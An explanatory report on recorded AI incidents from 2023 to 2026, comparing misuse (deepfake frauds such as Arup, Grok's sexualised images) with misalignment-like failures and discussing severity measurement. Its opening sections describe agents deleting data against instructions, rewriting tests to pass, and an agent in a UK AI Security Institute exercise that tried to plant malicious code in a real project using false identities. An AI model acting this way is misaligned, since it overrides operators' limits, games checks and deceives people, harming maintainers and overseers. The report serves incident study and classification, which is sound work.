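# What the 2023–2026 record of AI incidents shows about the severity of misuse and misalignment

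## What counts as misuse, misalignment and severity

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, as recorded by a database, a developer, a court or a news report. Since 2023, the record has come to include two kinds of event. In the first, people have used AI to defraud companies, make sexual images of others without their consent and break into computers. The second involves AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. Agents have deleted data, cheated on tests and entered outside systems when nobody told them to.

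So far, harm that people intended has been more visible than unintended harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of recorded incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by systems not working well enough fell. Misuse may also be capable of the most harm, but a list of past incidents cannot establish this alone, because the worst event of a kind can be far larger than everything before it. How much the record does support depends on which incidents count as misuse or misalignment and on how one measures harm.

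### Misuse, accident and misalignment-like failure

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which users of the online forum 4chan made hateful and violent recordings in celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' voice-synthesis model. This was misuse because the model worked as designed and the users intended the harm.

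An accident through lack of capability happens when someone relies on a system that cannot do its task well enough. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. A more accurate tool would have prevented those errors.

In a misalignment-like failure, an AI system knowingly or persistently acts against what its user or developer wanted, whatever the underlying cause. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an example from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set AI agents a cybersecurity exercise. One agent went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting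 it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. A more skilled agent would not have prevented this failure, and might have made it worse.

Here, a system acts "knowingly" if it goes ahead even though the relevant limit was in the text it was working from or was mentioned in its own written reasoning. The word does not imply anything about inner experience. A system acts "persistently" if it keeps trying after a refusal or a technical block.

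Reward hacking, which often falls under this heading, means raising the score that developers use to train or test a system without doing the task the score was meant to measure. For instance, a coding agent whose job is to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Whoever chose the score is then partly at fault. This is one reason for the "-like", which leaves open whether the cause was a stable goal inside the system, a badly chosen measure or something else.

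Intent sets misuse apart from the other two. A person acting on purpose leaves evidence, such as messages, bank transfers and testimony, that investigators know how to look for. But intent comes in degrees. Hoffmann points out that negligence and reckless disregard lie between malice and unforeseeable accident, and that outsiders seldom see enough of a company's decisions to classify a case with confidence. She treats an unclear case as unintentional unless evidence points the other way, so a tally that follows her rule will, if anything, understate deliberate harm.

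Accidents and misalignment-like failures are much harder to tell apart, since neither involves a person who wanted the harm and both can look the same from outside. Suppose a company tells an agent to leave its live database alone, and the agent erases it. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. The instruction may have dropped out of the text available to the model, as can happen in a long session. Or the agent may still have had the instruction, mentioned it in its working notes, and erased the data anyway because that was the quickest way to finish the job. The company loses the same data in all three cases, but only the last is a misalignment-like failure.

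An agent's own account of an incident does not settle how to classify it, because a language model can easily write a plausible confession or a plausible excuse. Eurasia Review warns that an agent's fluent explanation of its conduct is no substitute for tool logs, network records and accounts from the people affected. Where nobody kept or published the logs, the most accurate label is often "unclear".

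### Six mechanisms of harm and the "control incident"

Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts harm into six mechanisms, a finer division than misuse and accident. She derived them from more than 200 reviewed incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | Who intends harm | An example from Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
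| Harm by design | Developer and, as a rule, user | "Nudify" apps, which produce sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | User only | State-sponsored hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attacker | Experiments in which flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could send a car towards oncoming traffic |
| AI failures | Nobody | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of a programme's beneficiaries |
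| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers who invalidated English tests after voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks scheduling software that worked as intended but gave staff constantly changing shifts |

Misuse, as defined above, covers Hoffmann's first two rows, as long as a person used the system to do harm. This report merges them because the available information on 48 incidents in her random sample did not show whether someone had abused an ordinary model or built one to do harm, and the victim's loss is the same either way.

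Hoffmann has no separate category for misalignment, so it would have to go under AI failures, defined broadly as errors, malfunctions, degraded performance and biased output. That groups the agent with the false identities with the algorithm that could not count care hours. The grouping may matter little for preventing harm in general, but it hides the distinction needed here, between a system that could not do what people wanted and one that could but did something else.

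On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition that comes closer in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and uses the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term does not indicate how intelligent the system is.

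A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore count an action as instructed if it results from text an attacker planted for the agent to obey (a prompt injection) or from a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that someone built into the model. An unauthorised payment or movement of machinery can qualify as a control incident, even if no hacking is involved.

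This test is useful because it depends on who directed the agent rather than on the agent's reasons, and we can often determine that from logs. However, an agent that exceeds a limit through confusion meets the definition as readily as one that knew about the limit, so control incidents include some accidents along with misalignment-like failures. Earlier slides from NIST propose one category for attacks on AI and another for "AI-induced incidents", which includes both misuse and malfunction. That grouping could not support a comparison between deliberate and undirected harm.

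### Harm done and harm that might have followed

Realised severity is the harm an incident did, measured in money, people affected, injury or lost data. Potential severity is the harm it could have done if one or more circumstances had been different. A near miss is an incident in which a harmful course of events began but little or no harm followed, though its potential severity may be large.

Institutions disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the organisation's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserved "AI incident" for events that caused actual harm and classed potential harm as a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, as this report does, and notes that there was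 still no consensus definition as of July 2025.

For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The UK agent's attempt on the open-source project looks like a near miss by that standard, since a human outsider stopped it. NIST, NSA and CISA instead define a "near-miss" as an event that came close to a breach of control, whether or not it came close to harm. The UK episode would be a full control incident under their definition, not a near-miss.

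Potential severity needs more care than realised severity because it depends on which circumstances one changes. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the damage might have stayed within one project, or it might have spread if other software had then incorporated that project. Each added assumption raises the estimated severity but makes the outcome less likely, so a figure for potential severity means little unless the assumptions are listed with it. Even whether harm occurred can be hard to determine. In an older set of annotations on the AI Incident Database, 44 of 100 incidents are labelled "unclear/unknown" on whether harm occurred or was narrowly missed.

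### How the databases assign severity

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents built mainly from news reports. Anyone can submit a source, which human editors attach to an existing incident or use to open a new record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes each record as based on at least one report. Under the current guide, editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To assess causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record allegations without deciding whether they are true. The collection normally excludes errors that occur only in testing, which matters for misalignment-like failures because some of them first appear in tests.

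The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds a layer of classification to those records. A language model reads the reports and classifies each incident by cause, domain and severity, now across 13 categories of harm with five levels each. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains the original two-step method. The model first summarised the incident and identified the harms; a separate call then rated their severity from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the news reports had led to misclassifications. The levels run from Negligible, which includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, to Catastrophic. MIT FutureTech used a closely related scale in a survey of experts, with these bands for two of the categories:

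| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under $10,000 | None to minor injuries |
| 2. Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3. Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4. Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5. Catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

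The financial scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, apparently an oversight. In the middle of the scale, each level covers losses about a hundred times as large as the level below, so a rating error of one level is substantial. Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, with more disagreement in the qualitative categories than in the quantitative ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, though the supporting article has not yet been published.

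### Severity profiles and their tails

A severity profile is the way incidents of one kind are spread over levels of severity, from trivial to catastrophic. Its tail is the rare, most severe end. In an invented set of ten incidents, six cost $5,000 each, three cost $200,000 each and one costs $20 million. The largest accounts for 97% of the $20.63 million total. The median cost is $5,000, but the average is just over $2 million. On the five-level scale, the ten ratings average 1.5, halfway between Negligible and Minor, even though one incident caused nearly all the losses.

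Ten incidents of another, steadier kind might cost $100,000 each. After nine incidents of each kind, before the $20 million event, the steady kind has cost $900,000 and the uneven kind $630,000, so the steady kind looks worse. After the tenth of each, the uneven kind has cost about twenty times as much as the steady kind. The first nine uneven incidents may have given no sign of the tenth. The greatest harm seen so far may therefore be far smaller than the greatest possible harm. This applies to misuse as much as to misalignment, since either could cause rare and much larger harms that are not yet in the record.

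Comparing the profiles also requires some idea of exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened, such as agent runs or miles driven. Ten deletions would be alarming in a thousand agent runs but might not be in a billion. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* makes the general point that raw incident counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems and how often harm occurs per unit of use. A rise in recorded fraud could come from any of the three.

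## The Arup video call and AI-enabled fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video call with people he believed were senior colleagues. They were deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people's faces or voices. The same tools produce sexual and political deepfakes, whose harm is hard to express in money, but a fraud like this one leaves bank records of the loss. The Arup case has become the standard example of AI fraud, and later retellings have added details that police never confirmed.

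### What happened in Hong Kong

The fraud began with a message about a "confidential transaction" that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain, Dezeen reported. The employee had doubts but put them aside, according to Fortune (2024). On the video call, the fraudsters impersonated everyone except the employee. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to imitate their voices. The employee made 15 transfers, averaging about $1.7 million each, to five local bank accounts. He learned of the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January, after the money had left Arup's accounts.

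Accounts differ on whether the fake colleagues could hold a conversation. Chan said the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and that there was no dialogue with the victim, according to TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*. In a later Czech account, Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama*, the fakes answer the employee's questions. Playing recorded clips takes much less technical skill than running several convincing fakes live, so the two accounts imply quite different things about what AI could do in early 2024. The police account deserves more weight because it came from the investigators, though they were speaking early in the case. If they were right, the set-up probably did as much as the technology to deceive the employee. He saw several familiar faces, and a senior person had asked him to keep a secret.

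Police did not name the company at first. Arup identified itself in May 2024 and told the Financial Times that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. Arup also said that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or compromised its internal systems. Hong Kong police said they had not seen a bogus video conference used in this way in the city before, the South China Morning Post reported. The evidence for the loss and the basic method is therefore better than for most AI incidents, because it comes from both the police and the victim. These accounts do not establish who committed the fraud, which software they used or how much of the money, if any, Arup got back. About two years later, Lupa.cz wrote that police had reportedly still not found the perpetrators.

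On the five-level severity scale described earlier, a loss of $25.6 million is Substantial, the middle level.

### A larger scheme made of smaller thefts

On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that three men and their co-conspirators stole about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*. The group allegedly picked accounting employees who could approve large payments and sent them a message, supposedly from the chief executive, asking them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A call followed in which AI reproduced the chief executive's voice and sometimes image. The fake executive then passed the employee on to a fake lawyer, who gave the payment instructions. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam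 businesses* (2026) describes how one defendant allegedly played many of the lawyers himself from a handwritten script, which included lines to discourage victims from talking to colleagues. These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three men were still pending when prosecutors announced the charges, according to IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs*.

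Prosecutors listed six thefts totalling about $32 million. The largest, $11.58 million from a British financial technology company, is less than half of Arup's loss. Other publicised cases are smaller still. In May 2026, Singapore police described a victim who lost at least $4.9 million (presumably Singapore dollars) after a Zoom call with a fake prime minister, according to The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong*.

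Arup's loss may therefore still be the largest well-documented one from a single deepfake fraud, but this is uncertain. Prosecutors did not itemise the thefts that made up about $97 million of the alleged $129 million, and one of those could be larger than Arup's. Companies can also keep quiet about fraud. Arup did not publicly confirm that it had been defrauded until more than three months after the police report.

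The indictment also shows how much a severity profile depends on what one counts as an incident, even when the money lost is the same. The alleged scheme would be Severe, one level above Arup, if counted as a single incident. If each victim is counted separately, all six itemised thefts are Substantial.

### The FBI's count

Most victims lose far less than these companies did. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893.3 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses that year. The AI-related losses were about 35 times what Arup lost.

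Based on the FBI's totals, the mean AI-related loss was about $39,900, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. The FBI gives no median, but the typical loss is probably much smaller than the mean.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Mean AI-related loss | Mean loss, all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 | $118,500 |
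| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech or customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence or romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | $1,400 |

Business email compromise is fraud that uses hacked or imitated email and, increasingly, calls to trick organisations or individuals into sending payments to the wrong account. The Arup fraud is an example. One more complaint with a loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled both the total and the mean for AI-related cases of this type, so the mean, which is based on 135 complaints, is not very informative.

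The overall AI-related mean is high mainly because of the kinds of fraud involved. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If each AI-related complaint in the FBI's breakdown had cost the average for its type of crime, the mean would have been about $49,000 instead of about $59,000. Both figures are above the overall AI-related mean of $39,900 because the breakdown covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and $798.6 million of the losses, a difference the report does not explain. The mix of crimes therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gap in mean loss between AI-related and ordinary complaints. For romance and tech support fraud, AI-related losses were smaller than the average for the same type of crime.

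### What "AI-related" leaves out and lets in

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. Nobody has to examine a recording or establish which tool the criminals used.

This misses every victim who did not notice the AI or did not think to mention it. Someone who wires money after reading a fluent email has no way to tell whether a chatbot wrote it. If the thefts alleged in the indictment were spread evenly over the 20 months, the group took about $77 million in 2025, more than double the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise that year. Some victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI, so the comparison does not give the size of the undercount, but it suggests that the undercount is large.

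The label can also cover cases in which AI played little or no part. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" product would include a reference to AI even if the criminals used none. A victim may suspect a deepfake when the caller was a skilled human impersonator. When criminals did use AI, the count includes the whole loss even if they used it only to make a profile picture.

Investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, while losses with a reported AI connection were $632 million. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because the gap would be the same if most of those frauds had involved no AI.

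The count doesn't show a trend yet either, because the FBI's three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over marks the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024. Official figures from elsewhere are less useful. India's national reporting portal recorded losses of roughly ₹36,450 crore by February 2025, according to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*, but that figure covers cyber fraud in general.

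Some published figures are much larger. CIOL cites a Deloitte projection that starts from $12.3 billion in US fraud losses facilitated by generative AI. That is almost 14 times the FBI's 2025 count, and close to the $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime of every kind that people reported to the FBI in 2023. Many victims never report, so the true figure could be well above the FBI's, but a projection should not be treated as a count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily informal claims can be reported as stronger evidence. The AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud a "default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

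In the same paper, Abraham and colleagues had no direct measure of how widely people use deepfake tools, so they estimated it from the number of stars that users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody has counted attempted deepfake frauds either, so the average loss per attempt is unknown.

### How much of the loss AI added

The loss AI added is the difference between what criminals stole and what they would have stolen without it, so even a perfect count of AI-related losses would not measure how much harm AI caused. Suppose a gang uses cloned voices to contact 1,000 companies, and three pay $1 million each. The AI-related loss is $3 million. If the gang could have contacted the same companies without AI, and two would have paid, AI added $1 million. If it could have contacted only 500, and one would have paid, AI added $2 million.

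The fraud against the Arup employee might have failed without AI. According to Lupa.cz, he suspected phishing (a message designed to trick the recipient) and sent nothing until the call. But without AI, the fraudsters might have tried a voice call with a good actor or moved on to another company, so AI may have added less to total fraud losses than Arup lost. In the scheme described in the 2026 indictment, AI was allegedly used to imitate the chief executives, but the fake lawyers, non-disclosure agreements and urging of secrecy would have worked in much the same way twenty years ago.

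Ordinary payment fraud was already costly. The FBI describes a 2025 case in which a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, and it does not mention AI. Total losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. I would expect a steeper rise if deepfakes had added a great deal to this kind of fraud, although better defences could have offset the increase.

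Investment fraud losses grew quickly, from $4.57 billion in 2023 to $8.65 billion in 2025. The investment fraud losses labelled as AI-related in 2025 equal about 15% of that increase. AI's actual contribution could be larger, because some unlabelled cases may have involved AI, or smaller, because criminals would have stolen some of the labelled money anyway. The data do not allow a good estimate, and the FBI's $893 million figure does not measure how much AI cost fraud victims.

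### Why single losses stay limited while the total can grow

The loss from a fraud is limited by what the victim can pay, and often by company controls on how much one employee can pay out. According to Biometric Update, an employee at a New York investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million to the alleged $129 million group in October 2024, but the bank's back office stopped it. Simpler checks can work too. According to CIOL, a Ferrari executive ended a call from a cloned voice of the company's chief executive after asking a question that only the real chief executive could answer. At Arup, the check with headquarters came after the fifteenth transfer. The loss might have been under $2 million if the check had come after the first.

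Victims can sometimes get money back if they act quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The Oregon city's bank could recall its payment because the team had frozen the receiving account weeks earlier over another fraud, which led the receiving bank to raise the alarm. The 3,900 cases are a small share of a million complaints, and recovery was probably more likely in them than in the rest. Complaints involving cryptocurrency also account for about 74% of AI-related losses, and criminals use cryptocurrency because it makes money harder to trace.

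Savings often limit how much an individual can lose. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Complainants aged 17 or younger lost $126,391 in total.

None of this limits the number of victims. Total losses equal the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per success, so AI can raise them just by increasing the number of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and yields $100,000, an attempt is worth making only when it costs less than $100. If writing messages and making calls by hand costs $150 per target and AI cuts this to $10, many people who were not worth defrauding now are, even though no victim loses more than before.

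The alleged $129 million scheme fits this pattern. Its members targeted thousands of companies, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). If the other thefts were about as large as the six itemised ones, about 24 thefts succeeded, or roughly 1% of targets even if "thousands" means only 2,000. Smaller thefts would imply more successes. The FBI says criminals use AI in investment fraud to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Many groups can do this at once without coordinating.

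A single fraud much larger than Arup's would need either a richer victim with weak payment controls or a way to take money from many victims at once, for example through a payment service they share. Past losses from one victim at a time are weak evidence of how likely a fraud on many at once is.

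## Grok's sexualised images and other deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes have already affected a very large number of people at once, which no documented AI fraud has yet done. For about two weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Two separate estimates put the number of sexualised images in the millions. This was misuse, since users asked for the images, but xAI's decisions about its product strongly affected how many were made.

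### What the product allowed

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone could reply to a photograph, mention the account and describe a change, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture without needing the consent of the person in it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and other users then replied with sexual requests.

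The image-editing feature launched on 29 December, according to Holyrood. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. These figures cannot separate the effects of the new feature, Musk's posts and users seeing others do the same thing, because all three happened at around the same time.

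X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, so much of the drop seems to have come before X announced the full ban. AI Forensics could still produce far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app.

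News reports also quoted an "apology" from Grok for sexualising a picture of two young girls on 28 December. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's “apology”* (2026) points out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it and that xAI had not issued it. The apology is therefore not evidence of what the company knew or planned to do.

### How many images, and how many of children

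The larger estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million Grok had posted. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used an AI model to describe 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users, and did not estimate a total.

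| Estimate | Images examined | Share sexualised | Estimated total | Images of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million | No estimate |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 20,000 at random, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% (anyone) | 3.0 million | 101 in the sample, about 23,000 in total |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% (anyone in minimal attire) | No estimate | 30 in minimal attire, no total |

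For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* among *n* images is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For CCDH's 65%, this is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either side of 3.0 million. The estimate for children is less precise because each of the 101 images in the sample represents about 231 on X. Sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The margin for the New York Times figure would be under 0.2 points if the reporters chose their 525,000 images at random, but the article does not describe their method. Bouchaud's margin would be about 0.7 points if his images were a random sample, but he calls his collection non-exhaustive and does not claim that it represents all of Grok's output.

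Definitions matter far more than these margins. CCDH counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The New York Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If that also held for CCDH's sexualised images, about 53% of all images would show sexualised women, so leaving out men would explain about half of the gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41%.

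The figures for children are uncertain. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those images were not sexualised. He looked through them and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. His share would imply about 7,000 such images among all 4.6 million, rather than CCDH's 23,000. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference, but the two counts used different definitions, and Bouchaud's period ended just as the surge began. Neither Bouchaud nor CCDH could verify anyone's age.

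CCDH did not say how many of the people pictured had consented, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualised under its definition. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. The AI detection company Copyleaks looked specifically for images made without consent and found roughly one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, Indicator reported. The two figures do not contradict each other, because Copyleaks called its count conservative and looked at a single day near the start of the surge, but the number of non-consensual images remains uncertain. All these estimates leave out images people made privately on Grok's app and website.

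CCDH is a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over earlier research. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. But the New York Times, using its own method, also put the number of images at more than a million, so CCDH is not the only source for the scale.

### What regulators have done

Authorities in several countries began inquiries within weeks, and some countries banned Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

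Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

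Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. In an update on 14 October, it said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X moderated what they reported. Ofcom would now decide whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots.

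xAI, now called SpaceXAI, did restrict that service after talks with Ofcom. It first blocked images of real people in revealing clothing and later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool. These measures may not have worked fully. Reuters had found Grok still sexualising images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

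### One incident or three million

A sexualised image mainly harms the person it shows, and most of that harm is not financial. A woman who finds an altered picture of herself under her own post may feel humiliated or frightened, or may stop posting. Most of these images would wrongly be rated Negligible on the earlier scales for financial loss and physical harm.

The number of images is a poor measure of severity because it counts an image of an adult in a bikini the same as one of a sexualised child. The harm also continues after Grok posts an image, because people can keep finding it. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible, according to Holyrood.

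The number of victims would be a better measure than the number of images, but nobody knows it. Conger and colleagues report that MrDeepfakes, an older forum for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At that rate, 3.0 million images would mean very roughly 270,000 people. The real number could be higher, since Bouchaud found that only 6% of Grok's images showed recognisable public figures, and ordinary users probably appeared in fewer images each. It could also be lower if many people altered pictures of themselves.

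The choice of unit changes how the episode compares with the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025.

| Unit of count | Grok episode | AI-related complaints to the FBI | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, or one complaint | 1 | 22,364 | The complaints |
| Victim | About 270,000, at 11 images each | About 22,000, at one victim each | Grok, by about 12 times |
| Image, or one complaint | 1.8 to 3.0 million | 22,364 | Grok, by 80 to 134 times |

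In money, the complaints would come first again, with $893.3 million in reported losses against no published estimate for Grok.

The unit of counting also changes the shape of a severity profile. The Grok episode is a very harmful event in the tail if it counts as one incident, but counting each image turns it into millions of smaller incidents and the tail largely disappears, although the harm is the same. Databases use different units. The FBI receives a separate complaint from each victim, while OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) groups news articles about the episode under one entry. Comparing entries from the two would make fraud look far more common than sexual deepfakes, largely because of this difference in units.

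The most useful record would count Grok as one incident and include estimates of how many victims and images there were. Measuring the harm requires the number of victims. Counting it as one incident makes sense for prevention, because the images came through one product that one company could change, whereas when one fraud gang stops, others can carry on.

### The study of 296 deepfake incidents

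Most deepfake tools have no single owner who can restrict them. In an April 2026 paper, Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025, before the Grok episode. They wanted to know whether incidents had risen faster than media attention and the use of deepfake tools would predict.

They estimated exposure from the GitHub stars mentioned earlier, with each star counting for half as much after two years. Google searches for "deepfake" stood in for media attention. Their model then predicted the number of incidents in each month *t*:

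log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*t*² + *b*₃(media attention) + log(exposure)

The "excess" for a month is log(observed incidents ÷ expected incidents). An algorithm looked for dates when the average excess shifted and, in the main analysis, found a lasting rise from March 2022. Over the 43 months from then until the data ended, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run level, and the database recorded 6.5 deepfake incidents a month, compared with 0.3 or fewer before March 2022.

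Recorded incidents clearly rose, but the date of the break is uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues tried other weights for old stars, the main break moved from March to February 2022, and in one rerun it fell in September 2021. In a finer division of the same series, the excess does not rise above the long-run average until January 2023. They link the March 2022 break to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but in their own list of projects they write that Roop set off a "viral explosion" in 2023. The raw counts also surged that year.

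It is also uncertain how long the elevated level lasted. When the data are divided more finely, the level falls almost to the long-run average from February 2025, even though incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest rate in the data, because the number of GitHub stars had grown enough to offset the increase. This could mean that each use had become less likely to cause a recorded incident, or just that people were starring projects they never used. People can also use Grok without visiting GitHub, so the measure would miss that exposure.

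The formula already includes a curve over time (*b*₁*t* + *b*₂*t*²), so the excess measures only departures from that curve, not how much more dangerous deepfakes became.

Abraham and colleagues also report that the excess fell after TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020, and suggest that rules on large platforms can work. This is plausible, since Grok's output fell sharply after X imposed restrictions. But the TikTok result is weak evidence because it compares three months before the change with three months after, and at that time the database averaged fewer than one deepfake incident every three months.

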